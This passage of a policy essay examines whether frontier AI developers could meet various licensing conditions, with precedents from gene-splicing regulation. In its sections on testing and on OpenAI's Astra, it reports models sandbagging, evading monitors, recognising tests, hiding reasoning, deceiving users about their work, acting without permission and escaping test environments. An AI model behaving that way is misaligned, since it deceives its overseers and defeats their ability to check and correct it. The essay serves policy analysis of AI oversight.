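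Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI, also object to approving models one at a time. They argued in an essay the same day that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably work out how dangerous a model might become, so companies would carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to a licence that companies can obtain with today's tests, but a weaker one to a licence that puts the burden of proof on the developer, because an examiner who cannot tell how dangerous a model might become would have to refuse it. They presumably fear that a real examiner, with companies waiting and money at stake, would not refuse for long.

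### Amodei's proposals from June to November

Dario Amodei has become the best-known advocate of conditions that companies can meet. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains why Anthropic had for years mainly supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. He argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so strict rules could have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He writes that he had seen with Anthropic's own voluntary policy how easily a rigid list of requirements can lead to 95 per cent of the compliance effort going to items that matter very little.

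He thought the evidence was clear enough by June, mainly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. He proposed regulating frontier AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would undergo compulsory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either a government agency or private firms that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks in those areas, with safeguards against political favouritism. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report incidents.

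Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the proposals as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Amodei wrote that governments might need more aggressive measures if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials rather than airliners, but he did not want to get ahead of the evidence.

The essay is unclear about the burden of proof. In one sentence, the government blocks models that do not meet high standards of safety, which suggests that the developer must show that a model meets them. In the detailed list, the government blocks models that it has determined to be too risky, which suggests that the government must establish the risk. If testers could not say whether a model was safe, as happened with OpenAI's Astra, the government would block it under the first rule and probably allow its release under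 the second.

In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The most detailed version followed on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. They would apply only to the leading companies, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains in its summary:

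- *Risk assessment.* A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release. It would have to report serious incidents.
- *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
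- *Embedded evaluators.* Outside experts would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, on the pattern of bank supervision.
- *A speed limit on self-improvement.* After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. Safety work would be exempt.
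- *Pacing.* Regulators could stop the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives the same account of this rule. Amodei prefers it to a cap on compute.

The November outline is considerably stricter than the June one, under which the government could block only deployment. Now it could also stop a training run. The speed limit is new too. It addresses what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor, which builds another, with no human involved. He thinks that no AI can do this yet, that one may be able to soon, and that no company should let it.

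He still opposes a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build it safely.

The pacing rule matters most in determining whether a licence is strict or reachable, but Amodei barely specifies it. He gives no threshold and does not say how much safety has to improve to match a given gain in capability. A relaxed agency could accept better monitoring software, while a strict one could demand a reliable method for detecting hidden goals. That demand would make the licence unobtainable, although Amodei rejects a halt. Regulators could also block internal use, which would prevent Anthropic from keeping the model for its own research.

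Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company also used the delay to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

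### The replies

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will take Anthropic past the point where it can stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity 84 extra days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would give it 360 to 540. Even these figures are probably too high, because researchers could go on using the previous model during each wait. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do.

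Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that the industry could still get dangerously close to full self-improvement under Amodei's rules, and that the rules would not prevent progress from accelerating dramatically.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with several of the principles but doubts that they would constrain companies much. He writes that the major companies already test their models, and that a company could comply with the letter of the law with a risk report that gave the regulator little information. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build such systems safely, or of how it would notice if it could not. The promise to stop is a conditional ban, and only Anthropic judges whether the conditions are met.

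Critics in the industry make nearly the opposite complaint. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, had already called Amodei's ideas a "DMV for AI" in August, after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes Sacks predicting long delays, a Chinese victory and rules that protect incumbents. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, accusing Amodei of ignoring who would control the officials with the power to shut AI down.

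The worry about incumbents deserves some weight, because Anthropic went public in November and sells the products it wants the government to regulate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in September, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that the man proposing to set the pace was winning the race. But a rule that covers only frontier companies would leave most start-ups alone and mainly burden Anthropic and its closest rivals. Those rivals may prefer something looser. Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a plan that relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role.

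### Who means what they say

Ball suspects that sponsors of strict licences choose their conditions because nobody can meet them. No sponsor seems to have admitted this in public, though several have come close. The Future of Life Institute demanded proof of control and wrote in the same document that nobody knows how to control AGI, and Aguirre wrote openly of closing the gates. Lawmakers who adopted these schemes could not claim they were misled about the immediate effect.

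Russell is the sponsor who most clearly denies that the proposal is a ban. His denial is in tension with the text he signed, but it is consistent with his telling an interviewer that he would accept AGI tomorrow if it were safe. Harari's comment suggests that a developer would find him harder to satisfy. Neither man is hiding anything. A sponsor would be acting in bad faith if he told undecided legislators that developers could obtain the licence while telling supporters that they never would, but there is no public evidence of a sponsor doing this.

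The charge can also be made against people who propose reachable conditions and then lobby for weaker ones. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress. According to Politico's description, quoted in Merchant's *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports the same limits. The government would carry the burden of proof. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas.

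Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, called the November essay very good but said that Anthropic now has to be judged by its actions, because the October draft is the only federal bill it has supported. He doesn't believe that the draft was a mistake. Amodei has promised to make advocating for his five principles one of his top priorities, so Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. Supporters of a strict licence could be tested similarly, by asking them to sign a statement of the evidence that would satisfy the condition, with a number and a named examiner.

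### When the readings come apart

Suppose Congress had enacted the 2025 statement word for word, and a 2031 survey finds that 70 per cent of AI safety researchers are convinced a new method makes superintelligence controllable. A signatory who thinks like Bengio might well call this a broad consensus and support lifting the ban once the public agrees. One who thinks like Harari could ask why anyone needs the system and point to the 30 per cent who are unconvinced. Both could support their positions with comments they published on the day they signed.

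The company that developed the method would also have a grievance, because it spent years and perhaps billions of dollars on research that it understood the law to reward with permission. If the agency then asked for 90 per cent, other companies would conclude that safety research is not worth funding. If it accepted 70 per cent, people who had backed the law as a permanent ban would feel cheated and be less willing to sign the next compromise. The agency would have to choose between these groups without any guidance from the text of the law.

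Legislators could avoid much of this by specifying in the law the required percentage, the people to survey and the body that certifies the result. But each detail would lose votes. Setting the figure at 60 per cent would lose people who want a permanent ban, and setting it at 95 per cent would lose people who want the system soon.

Koremenos's work suggests a compromise in which the law fixes a date for review and leaves the standard loose. Congress might have to vote again every five years, whether or not anyone claimed to have met the condition. Neither side would then depend on how an agency interprets "broad". Advocates of an open ban would dislike this too, because companies would know exactly when to lobby.

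## Whether any developer could meet the conditions today

How close developers are to meeting a licence condition in December 2026 depends heavily on which condition the law contains. Some conditions require things that engineers already do on a smaller scale, while others have no agreed standard for success. Since September, OpenAI has published a good deal about what it can and cannot show for its GPT-6 models, which an examiner could use.

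### What anyone has proved about a neural network

The formal verification in the Future of Life Institute's Tier 3 follows a research programme that Tegmark helped start. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), he and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable AGI. Finke (2026) summarises their plan in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Researchers would use interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to extract the algorithm the network has learned. They would then state the safety requirement formally and attach a proof that the extracted program meets it. Checking such a proof is quick and mechanical even if finding it was very hard, so a user would not have to trust the AI that wrote it.

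David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, set out a broader version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A developer would need a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It would also need a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in that world model. The certificate could be a bound on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee, so this approach might one day be used to meet a licence condition that sets a numerical limit on that probability.

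Researchers have carried out small parts of this. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford verified experimental neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. For most of the networks they could prove, for example, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each network had only 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers. Entrants in a yearly verification contest have since worked on image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters, but they prove something much narrower, that the label stays the same when the picture is changed very slightly.

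Jason Gross and colleagues came closer to the Tegmark and Omohundro plan in 2024. They trained tiny transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to pick the largest of a few numbers. They then worked out how the networks did it and turned the explanation into a proof of minimum accuracy. The better they understood a network, the shorter the proof became. But small errors in the explanation added up, and the researchers identified this as a key obstacle to using the method.

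Companies do not publish the size of their leading models, but Buhl and colleagues use one trillion parameters in their illustrative safety case. Such a model would be about 7,000 times as large as the largest image classifier and 75 million times as large as the collision-avoidance networks.

AI may remove part of this obstacle, because it has become very good at writing proofs. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If AI can write proofs on that scale, a shortage of human labour will not hold verification back much longer.

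Someone still has to write down what the proof should establish, and there is no accepted formal statement of "controllable". Suppose the specification says that when an authorised person sends the stop signal, the computation ends within one second. Engineers could probably prove this about the power controller without looking at the neural network. The designers of the seL4 operating-system kernel did something comparable when they proved that its 8,700 lines of code do what its specification says. But a system that had already copied itself to another data centre would satisfy the one-second rule, and so would one that had talked the operator out of sending the signal.

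The institute wants proof that a system will never resist being turned off, so the specification has to define resistance. Copying itself elsewhere and threatening the operator clearly count. A truthful warning that a shutdown would cut the power to a hospital is harder to classify. People would want that warning, but a system trying to stay on could choose which truthful warnings to give in order to influence the operator. To separate an honest warning from manipulation, the specification would need a mathematical account of what the operator believes and how the system's words change those beliefs. In Dalrymple and colleagues' terms, the world model would have to include a model of people.

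"Robustness to malicious use", another item in the institute's specification, has a similar flaw. A student and a poisoner can ask a toxicology question in the same words, so a model cannot tell them apart from the question alone.

Nothing in logic rules out a proof of controllability. Rice's theorem (1953), which is sometimes cited against the idea, shows that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way. But a developer needs a proof for only one program, and can design that program to be easy to reason about. This is why the institute hopes for ordinary code with proofs attached. The approach is suited to tasks with a clear definition of success, such as running a kernel or checking a signature, but not well suited to a general assistant, because no one can specify in advance what a good answer to every request is.

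### How many clean trials a small risk needs

A numerical limit on risk avoids some of this, since the developer has only to show that catastrophes are rare enough. The obvious method is to run the system many times and look for failures. Suppose it fails with probability p in each trial, and n independent trials pass without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains compatible with the record, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

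(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the number of clean trials that a developer would need for any limit:

| Highest acceptable failure rate per trial | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

A single failure raises the first figure from 30,000 to about 47,000. If the developer then fixes the fault by retraining, it has a new system and, strictly speaking, the count starts again.

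For comparison, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. If every task had passed, OpenAI could have claimed a failure rate below about one in 18,000 per task. But monitors flagged some of Astra's work for serious misaligned behaviour, roughly half as often as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A flag is far less serious than a catastrophe, but the figures show how much testing a leading company does now and the lowest failure rate that testing could support.

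The limits in the licensing debate are also yearly, such as Russell's one in 100 million for losing control. If a trial means one year of running the system in the world, a developer would need 300 million clean years to show that it meets Russell's limit. Suppose the developer counts tasks instead, and the system does a million a day, or 365 million a year. To keep the yearly risk below one in 100 million, the risk per task must stay below about 3 in 10¹⁷. Showing this would take roughly 10¹⁷ clean trials, or about three and a half million years at a thousand trials a second. So no company could show by testing alone that it meets a limit like Russell's.

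The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and neither assumption holds for AI. Thirty thousand trials might consist of 300 situations repeated 100 times each. If the model always reacts the same way to the same situation, the developer has in effect run only 300 trials, and the bound is one in 100. All the trials also test the same trained model, so any flaw the tests fail to trigger is present in every trial.

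Testers also have trouble anticipating how models will be used. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described the limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. Long tasks gave a persistent model more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI sensibly built new tests from what it had learned, but they will not cover the next new kind of failure. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to gain further abilities soon and said that the company does not know what these will be and may not be testing for them.

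The worst difficulty is that a model might recognise tests. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a one in 20 chance that training has left a model with a hidden aim, and that such a model would spot every test and behave well in it. After 30,000 trials without a failure, the chance is still one in 20, because the model would have passed them all with or without a hidden aim.

Repeated testing can catch a deceptive model that recognises only some of its tests, provided it misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise one. GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its tests. A deceptive model with a one-half chance of recognising each test would get through 20 tests about one time in a million. But a more cautious model would misbehave only when it was sure that nobody was testing it. To catch that model, the examiner would need tests that look unmistakably real, which are hard to build safely for the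 most dangerous actions.

Reactor engineers have few trials to learn from, so they multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards to estimate how often all of them would fail. AI companies now use layers of protection too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four, intended to limit the damage if one fails. Three independent safeguards that each failed one time in 100 would fail together one time in a million. If the same models could defeat all three, for example because any model that could deceive its monitor could also escape its sandbox (the sealed environment in which it runs), the figure would be close to one in 100. No developer seems to have published failure rates for its layers, or an estimate of how often they would fail together.

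### Keeping a determined state out

A security condition protects the weights from theft, and here the law could at least refer to an existing scale. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels by the attackers that each should keep out:

| RAND level | Attackers to keep out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
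| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

Nevo and colleagues suggest that a level 5 attacker might have around a thousand people, years of preparation and up to a billion dollars for one operation. To withstand such an attack, they think a company would need completely isolated networks for training and research, special hardware that answers queries without ever releasing the weights, and physical limits on how much data can leave the building. In 2024 they did not think any company could reach this level of security yet, and they expected it to take at least five years and require help from national security agencies.

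The limit on outgoing data shows why this is expensive. A model of one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. A thief would need 93 days to extract it through a connection of one megabit a second. The same connection could carry only about 20,000 words a second to all customers combined, far too few for a popular chatbot. So a company could secure a research model this way much more easily than one with millions of users.

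No AI company has claimed to meet RAND's security level 5. When Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard for its models in May 2025, it excluded states that target the company specifically from the threats the standard covers. Those states are the threat that defines RAND's top levels. No independent assessor seems to have publicly placed any AI company at level 4 or 5 since then.

Companies have done more on security in 2026. For Astra, OpenAI lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of everything the model does in internal use. By November, it had decided that frontier training should run without live internet access and had cut its training systems off. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out. This is a step towards RAND's isolated networks, although the main purpose is to keep the model in. Anthropic's repairs during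 its autumn delay showed both effort and how many security problems there had been.

The threat has grown as well. When Nevo and colleagues wrote, the concern was that someone would steal the model. Since models got out of their test environments in the summer, a company also has to treat its own model as a possible insider threat. Outside attackers may soon have similarly capable models to help them. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reported that the US government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. A company that met RAND's level 4 on the assumptions of 2024 may not meet it in 2027.

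Still, a security condition suits a regulator better than the other conditions, because state intelligence agencies already do the kind of testing it requires. Such an agency could attack a company's systems with the means a hostile agency would use, and report whether it reached the model weights. If a private firm with ten people and three months fails to get in, that shows only that a team of that size could not do it in that time. The developer's own record is also weak evidence, since a skilled attacker can steal the weights without leaving a trace.

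### What OpenAI claims and concedes about alignment

OpenAI has classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, so it can no longer argue that its best model is too weak to do much harm by hacking. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards for such a model even during development. OpenAI now has to argue instead that the safeguards hold or that the model would not try to do harm.

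OpenAI does claim progress on the second point. In its overview, it describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and more likely to respect security boundaries and stay within its authorised scope. Besides the halved rate of flags on coding tasks, it reports that Astra was significantly less likely to take destructive actions, such as making unauthorised payments or deleting data, in realistic browsing and office settings.

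The same document acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor. Current models reason in text, called the chain of thought, before they act, and a second AI checks this text for signs of trouble. Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol did and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to underperform deliberately in evaluations, it did so undetected. When they asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. The Stack reports that the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

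An examiner would have to read these two findings together, because monitors would raise half as many flags if Astra did half as much wrong as Sol, or if it did just as much wrong and the monitors caught half as much of it. OpenAI can reasonably reply that it saw the evasion mostly when it instructed the model to evade. It also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent text, and it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This evidence makes it more likely that Astra behaves better than Sol, but it doesn't rule out that the monitors miss more. OpenAI itself concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

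Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its work through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so more of its reasoning can happen without being written down. OpenAI reportedly attributes little or none of Astra's lower readability to this design. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried mainly about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not.

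Testers outside the company see the same trend. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, and states that "alignment is not solved". The institute tests models before release, and one of the year's incidents happened during its own testing.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September is probably the best evidence that alignment tests can stop a release. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had got worse in two ways. It was more deceptive, and not always honest about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even where this might be unsafe.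 OpenAI still planned to use the same base model for further training, and by late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

A regulator should be pleased that the tests found something and that OpenAI acted on it. But OpenAI was comparing the model with its predecessor. It is much easier to show that a model is worse than the last one than to establish its absolute level of safety, which a licence with a numerical threshold would require. Also, a model that was better at deception might have passed the tests.

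OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out a more ambitious standard on 28 September. It argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the practical measures. Developers would set thresholds that block further progress and track whether models recognise tests. Automated graders would not see a model's reasoning, so that the model does not learn to write reasoning that pleases them. An unanswered alert would pause the run.

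The management rules are unusually specific. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes a process in which someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The head of research, the head of safety, the chief scientist and other senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims.

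All of these reviewers except perhaps the auditors work for the company that wants the run to continue. The guidelines also leave out deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings new complexity and makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which draws on safety engineering and law, describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as still nascent. Buhl and colleagues note that even in older industries there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics in those industries say that a safety case can give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and to review.

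A safety case would also go out of date quickly. Each one covers a single system. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of better prompting and tools and for some further training, after which the developer must write a new case. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months apart. A regulator that needed two years for a review, like the one in Harrow's third country, would be examining an obsolete model.

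In August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while smaller runs supplied more evidence of alignment. A developer in the evidence trap would have to rely on this kind of indirect evidence. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a safety review at every stage, but it wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm and that it depended heavily on security and sandboxes during research.

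OpenAI also wants a common limit on capability that companies would not cross until monitoring improves. Pachocki suggests a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as the milestone, and he expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse in the meantime. He would measure capability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A regulator could not use this measure yet. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the published values come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and that Pachocki admits they are hard to compare between laboratories.

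Good alignment evidence might not be enough to meet a condition about control, either. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to InfoCom, their reason is that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. By that argument, a developer could satisfy Aguirre's demand for alignment with human values and still fail his demand for controllability.

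### Whether a survey could register consensus

Several schemes, including the superintelligence statement and the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, depend on scientists reaching agreement. The largest survey of the field suggests that they are far from it. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most nevertheless thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The survey dates from late 2023, before any of the models discussed here, and opinion has probably changed since.

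The wording of the questions mattered a lot. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI, the median answer was 5 per cent. When they asked about the same outcome caused by a human failure to control AI, it was 10 per cent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. People who answer like this are not calculating a risk the way a reactor engineer does, and a regulator could not use their median to check a limit of one in 100 million a year. Even an estimate of only 1 per cent a year would be a million times above that limit.

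It is also unclear who should count as an expert. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI professionals and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being shut down. This idea is one of the main reasons people worry about controlling AI. A survey of AI researchers in general would include many who had not studied the question, while a survey of AI safety specialists would consist largely of people who entered the field because they were worried, or who work for the companies that want a licence.

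A treaty could appoint a council of experts instead. Finke considers asking it whether extinction within, say, 25 years is substantially less likely with the restrictions than without them. He thinks governments would hesitate to be bound by the answer, because they may weigh mass unemployment against loss of control differently from the council, or be more or less cautious. His alternative is to give the council a list of specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and have it judge whether they have been solved. Mathematicians generally agree on whether somebody has solved such a problem, and the council's list could include proof of safety. But Finke notes that a condition that is easy to verify tends to be a less accurate guide to the real risk, and researchers might solve every problem on the list and then find that it had left something out.

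Even if the question and the list of experts were settled, a survey today would produce a clear no, mostly because experts have no method for controlling a superintelligence to vote on. If somebody proposed one, a survey could show whether most specialists believed it worked, but not that the risk was below a given number.

The table gives the state of each condition for a top-tier system in December 2026.

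| Condition | State | What would change the entry |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of harm at all | Impossible in principle | Nothing. The legislature would have to accept some level of risk. |
| Loss-of-control risk below one in 100 million a year, shown by trials alone | Impossible in principle | Nothing. The developer would need another kind of argument. |
| The same limit, shown by any sound argument | Impossible now | Measured failure rates for each safeguard, with evidence that the safeguards do not fail together |
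| Formal proof that a shutdown mechanism works | Met in part, by comparable software | A published proof for the hardware and software around a leading model |
| Formal proof that the model itself is controllable | Impossible now | An agreed specification, and a proof of it for a network as large as those on sale |
| Security against criminals | Met in part | A pass from independent testers with similar means |
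| Security against a state's top-priority attack | Impossible now | A failed attack by a friendly intelligence agency using its full resources |
| Evidence of alignment | Met in part, by comparison with earlier models | An examiner who reliably finds hidden aims that others have planted in equally capable models |
| Broad scientific consensus | Not judgeable | A law that names the experts, the question and the percentage. The entry would then be "impossible now". |
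| Alignment with human values | Not judgeable | A definition that two examiners would apply in the same way |

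## Earlier licences that nobody could obtain

Governments have previously set conditions that nobody could meet at the time, for gene splicing, nuclear reactors, whaling, Antarctic mining and deep-seabed mining. In each case, the rules left open the possibility of permission later. Some conditions were technical, such as the need for a bacterium too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Others required political consent, such as the votes of three quarters of the governments in a commission. A few conditions that looked technical turned out to require consent as well.

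### Gene splicing and the weakened bacteria

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies. They mostly used *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and spread. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to resume them safely. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976.

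Under the guidelines, a researcher needed two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary bacteriology laboratory, to P4, a sealed facility with air locks, treated waste and gas-tight cabinets that scientists reach into through built-in gloves. Biological containment meant choosing bacteria, and carriers for the foreign DNA, that would die out if they escaped. It had three levels:

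- *EK1* was the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, called K-12, with ordinary carriers.
- *EK2* was a deliberately weakened system, in which the foreign DNA had at most a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory.
- *EK3* was an EK2 system whose weakness researchers had also confirmed with tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

The more closely the DNA's source was related to people, the stricter the requirements were. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, gives the levels for experiments with a mixture of fragments from an organism's whole DNA:

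| Source of the DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Adult tissue from primates, including humans | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Harmless plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

Some experiments were prohibited at every containment level, including cloning genes for botulinum toxin and deliberately releasing any organism with recombinant DNA.

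Hardly anyone could meet the requirements for human DNA. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), fewer than 30 facilities in the country had the potential to meet the P4 standard, and a new one with two small laboratory rooms would cost about $750,000. NIH's advisory committee had approved its first EK2 system only in April 1976. Nobody had an EK3 system, and the committee declined to define the tests for one because its development was still too far off, so a biologist seeking approval for one in 1976 could not have known what evidence to submit.

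When Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, released the guidelines, he admitted that the rules for DNA from mammals and birds "will effectively preclude experimentation until useful EK2 and EK3 systems are available", and that EK3 was so far off that requiring it amounted to a moratorium. But he also wrote that he wanted the research to go ahead with precautions that matched the possible hazards. Singer, who had helped organise the Asilomar meeting, explained that containment levels should start high because the hazards were speculative, and be lowered only on substantial evidence. NIH promised to review the guidelines at least once a year.

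The draft impact statement also contains a sketch of how to estimate the danger, which resembles the reactor engineers' method. In an imaginary low-risk experiment, a bacterium escapes one time in 100, survives one time in 10,000 and finds somewhere to multiply one time in a million:

10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion.

NIH had no data on the later steps, such as whether the bacterium would make a harmful protein, so it assumed they were certain to happen. The agency acknowledged that its estimate of one in a trillion had to be compared with the number of organisms, and a litre of culture can easily contain a trillion bacteria. The result therefore depended on the steps that nobody could estimate.

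Researchers met the EK2 condition fairly quickly. Roy Curtiss, a University of Alabama microbiologist who sat on the advisory committee, built a strain called χ1776. To build its cell wall, the strain needs a chemical that is scarce in the gut, and bile kills it. By January 1977 NIH had certified it for use with two carriers, along with one weakened virus. Fredrickson had warned that such crippled organisms might struggle even in the laboratory, and many researchers did find χ1776 hard to grow.

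The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows how scientists behaved while nobody could yet meet the strictest conditions. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) describes three main teams, at Harvard, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Genentech, a small new company.

The UCSF team started with rat insulin, which did not require P4. One of its researchers cloned the gene with a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team then repeated the work with a certified carrier and announced the result in May 1977 without mentioning the breach.

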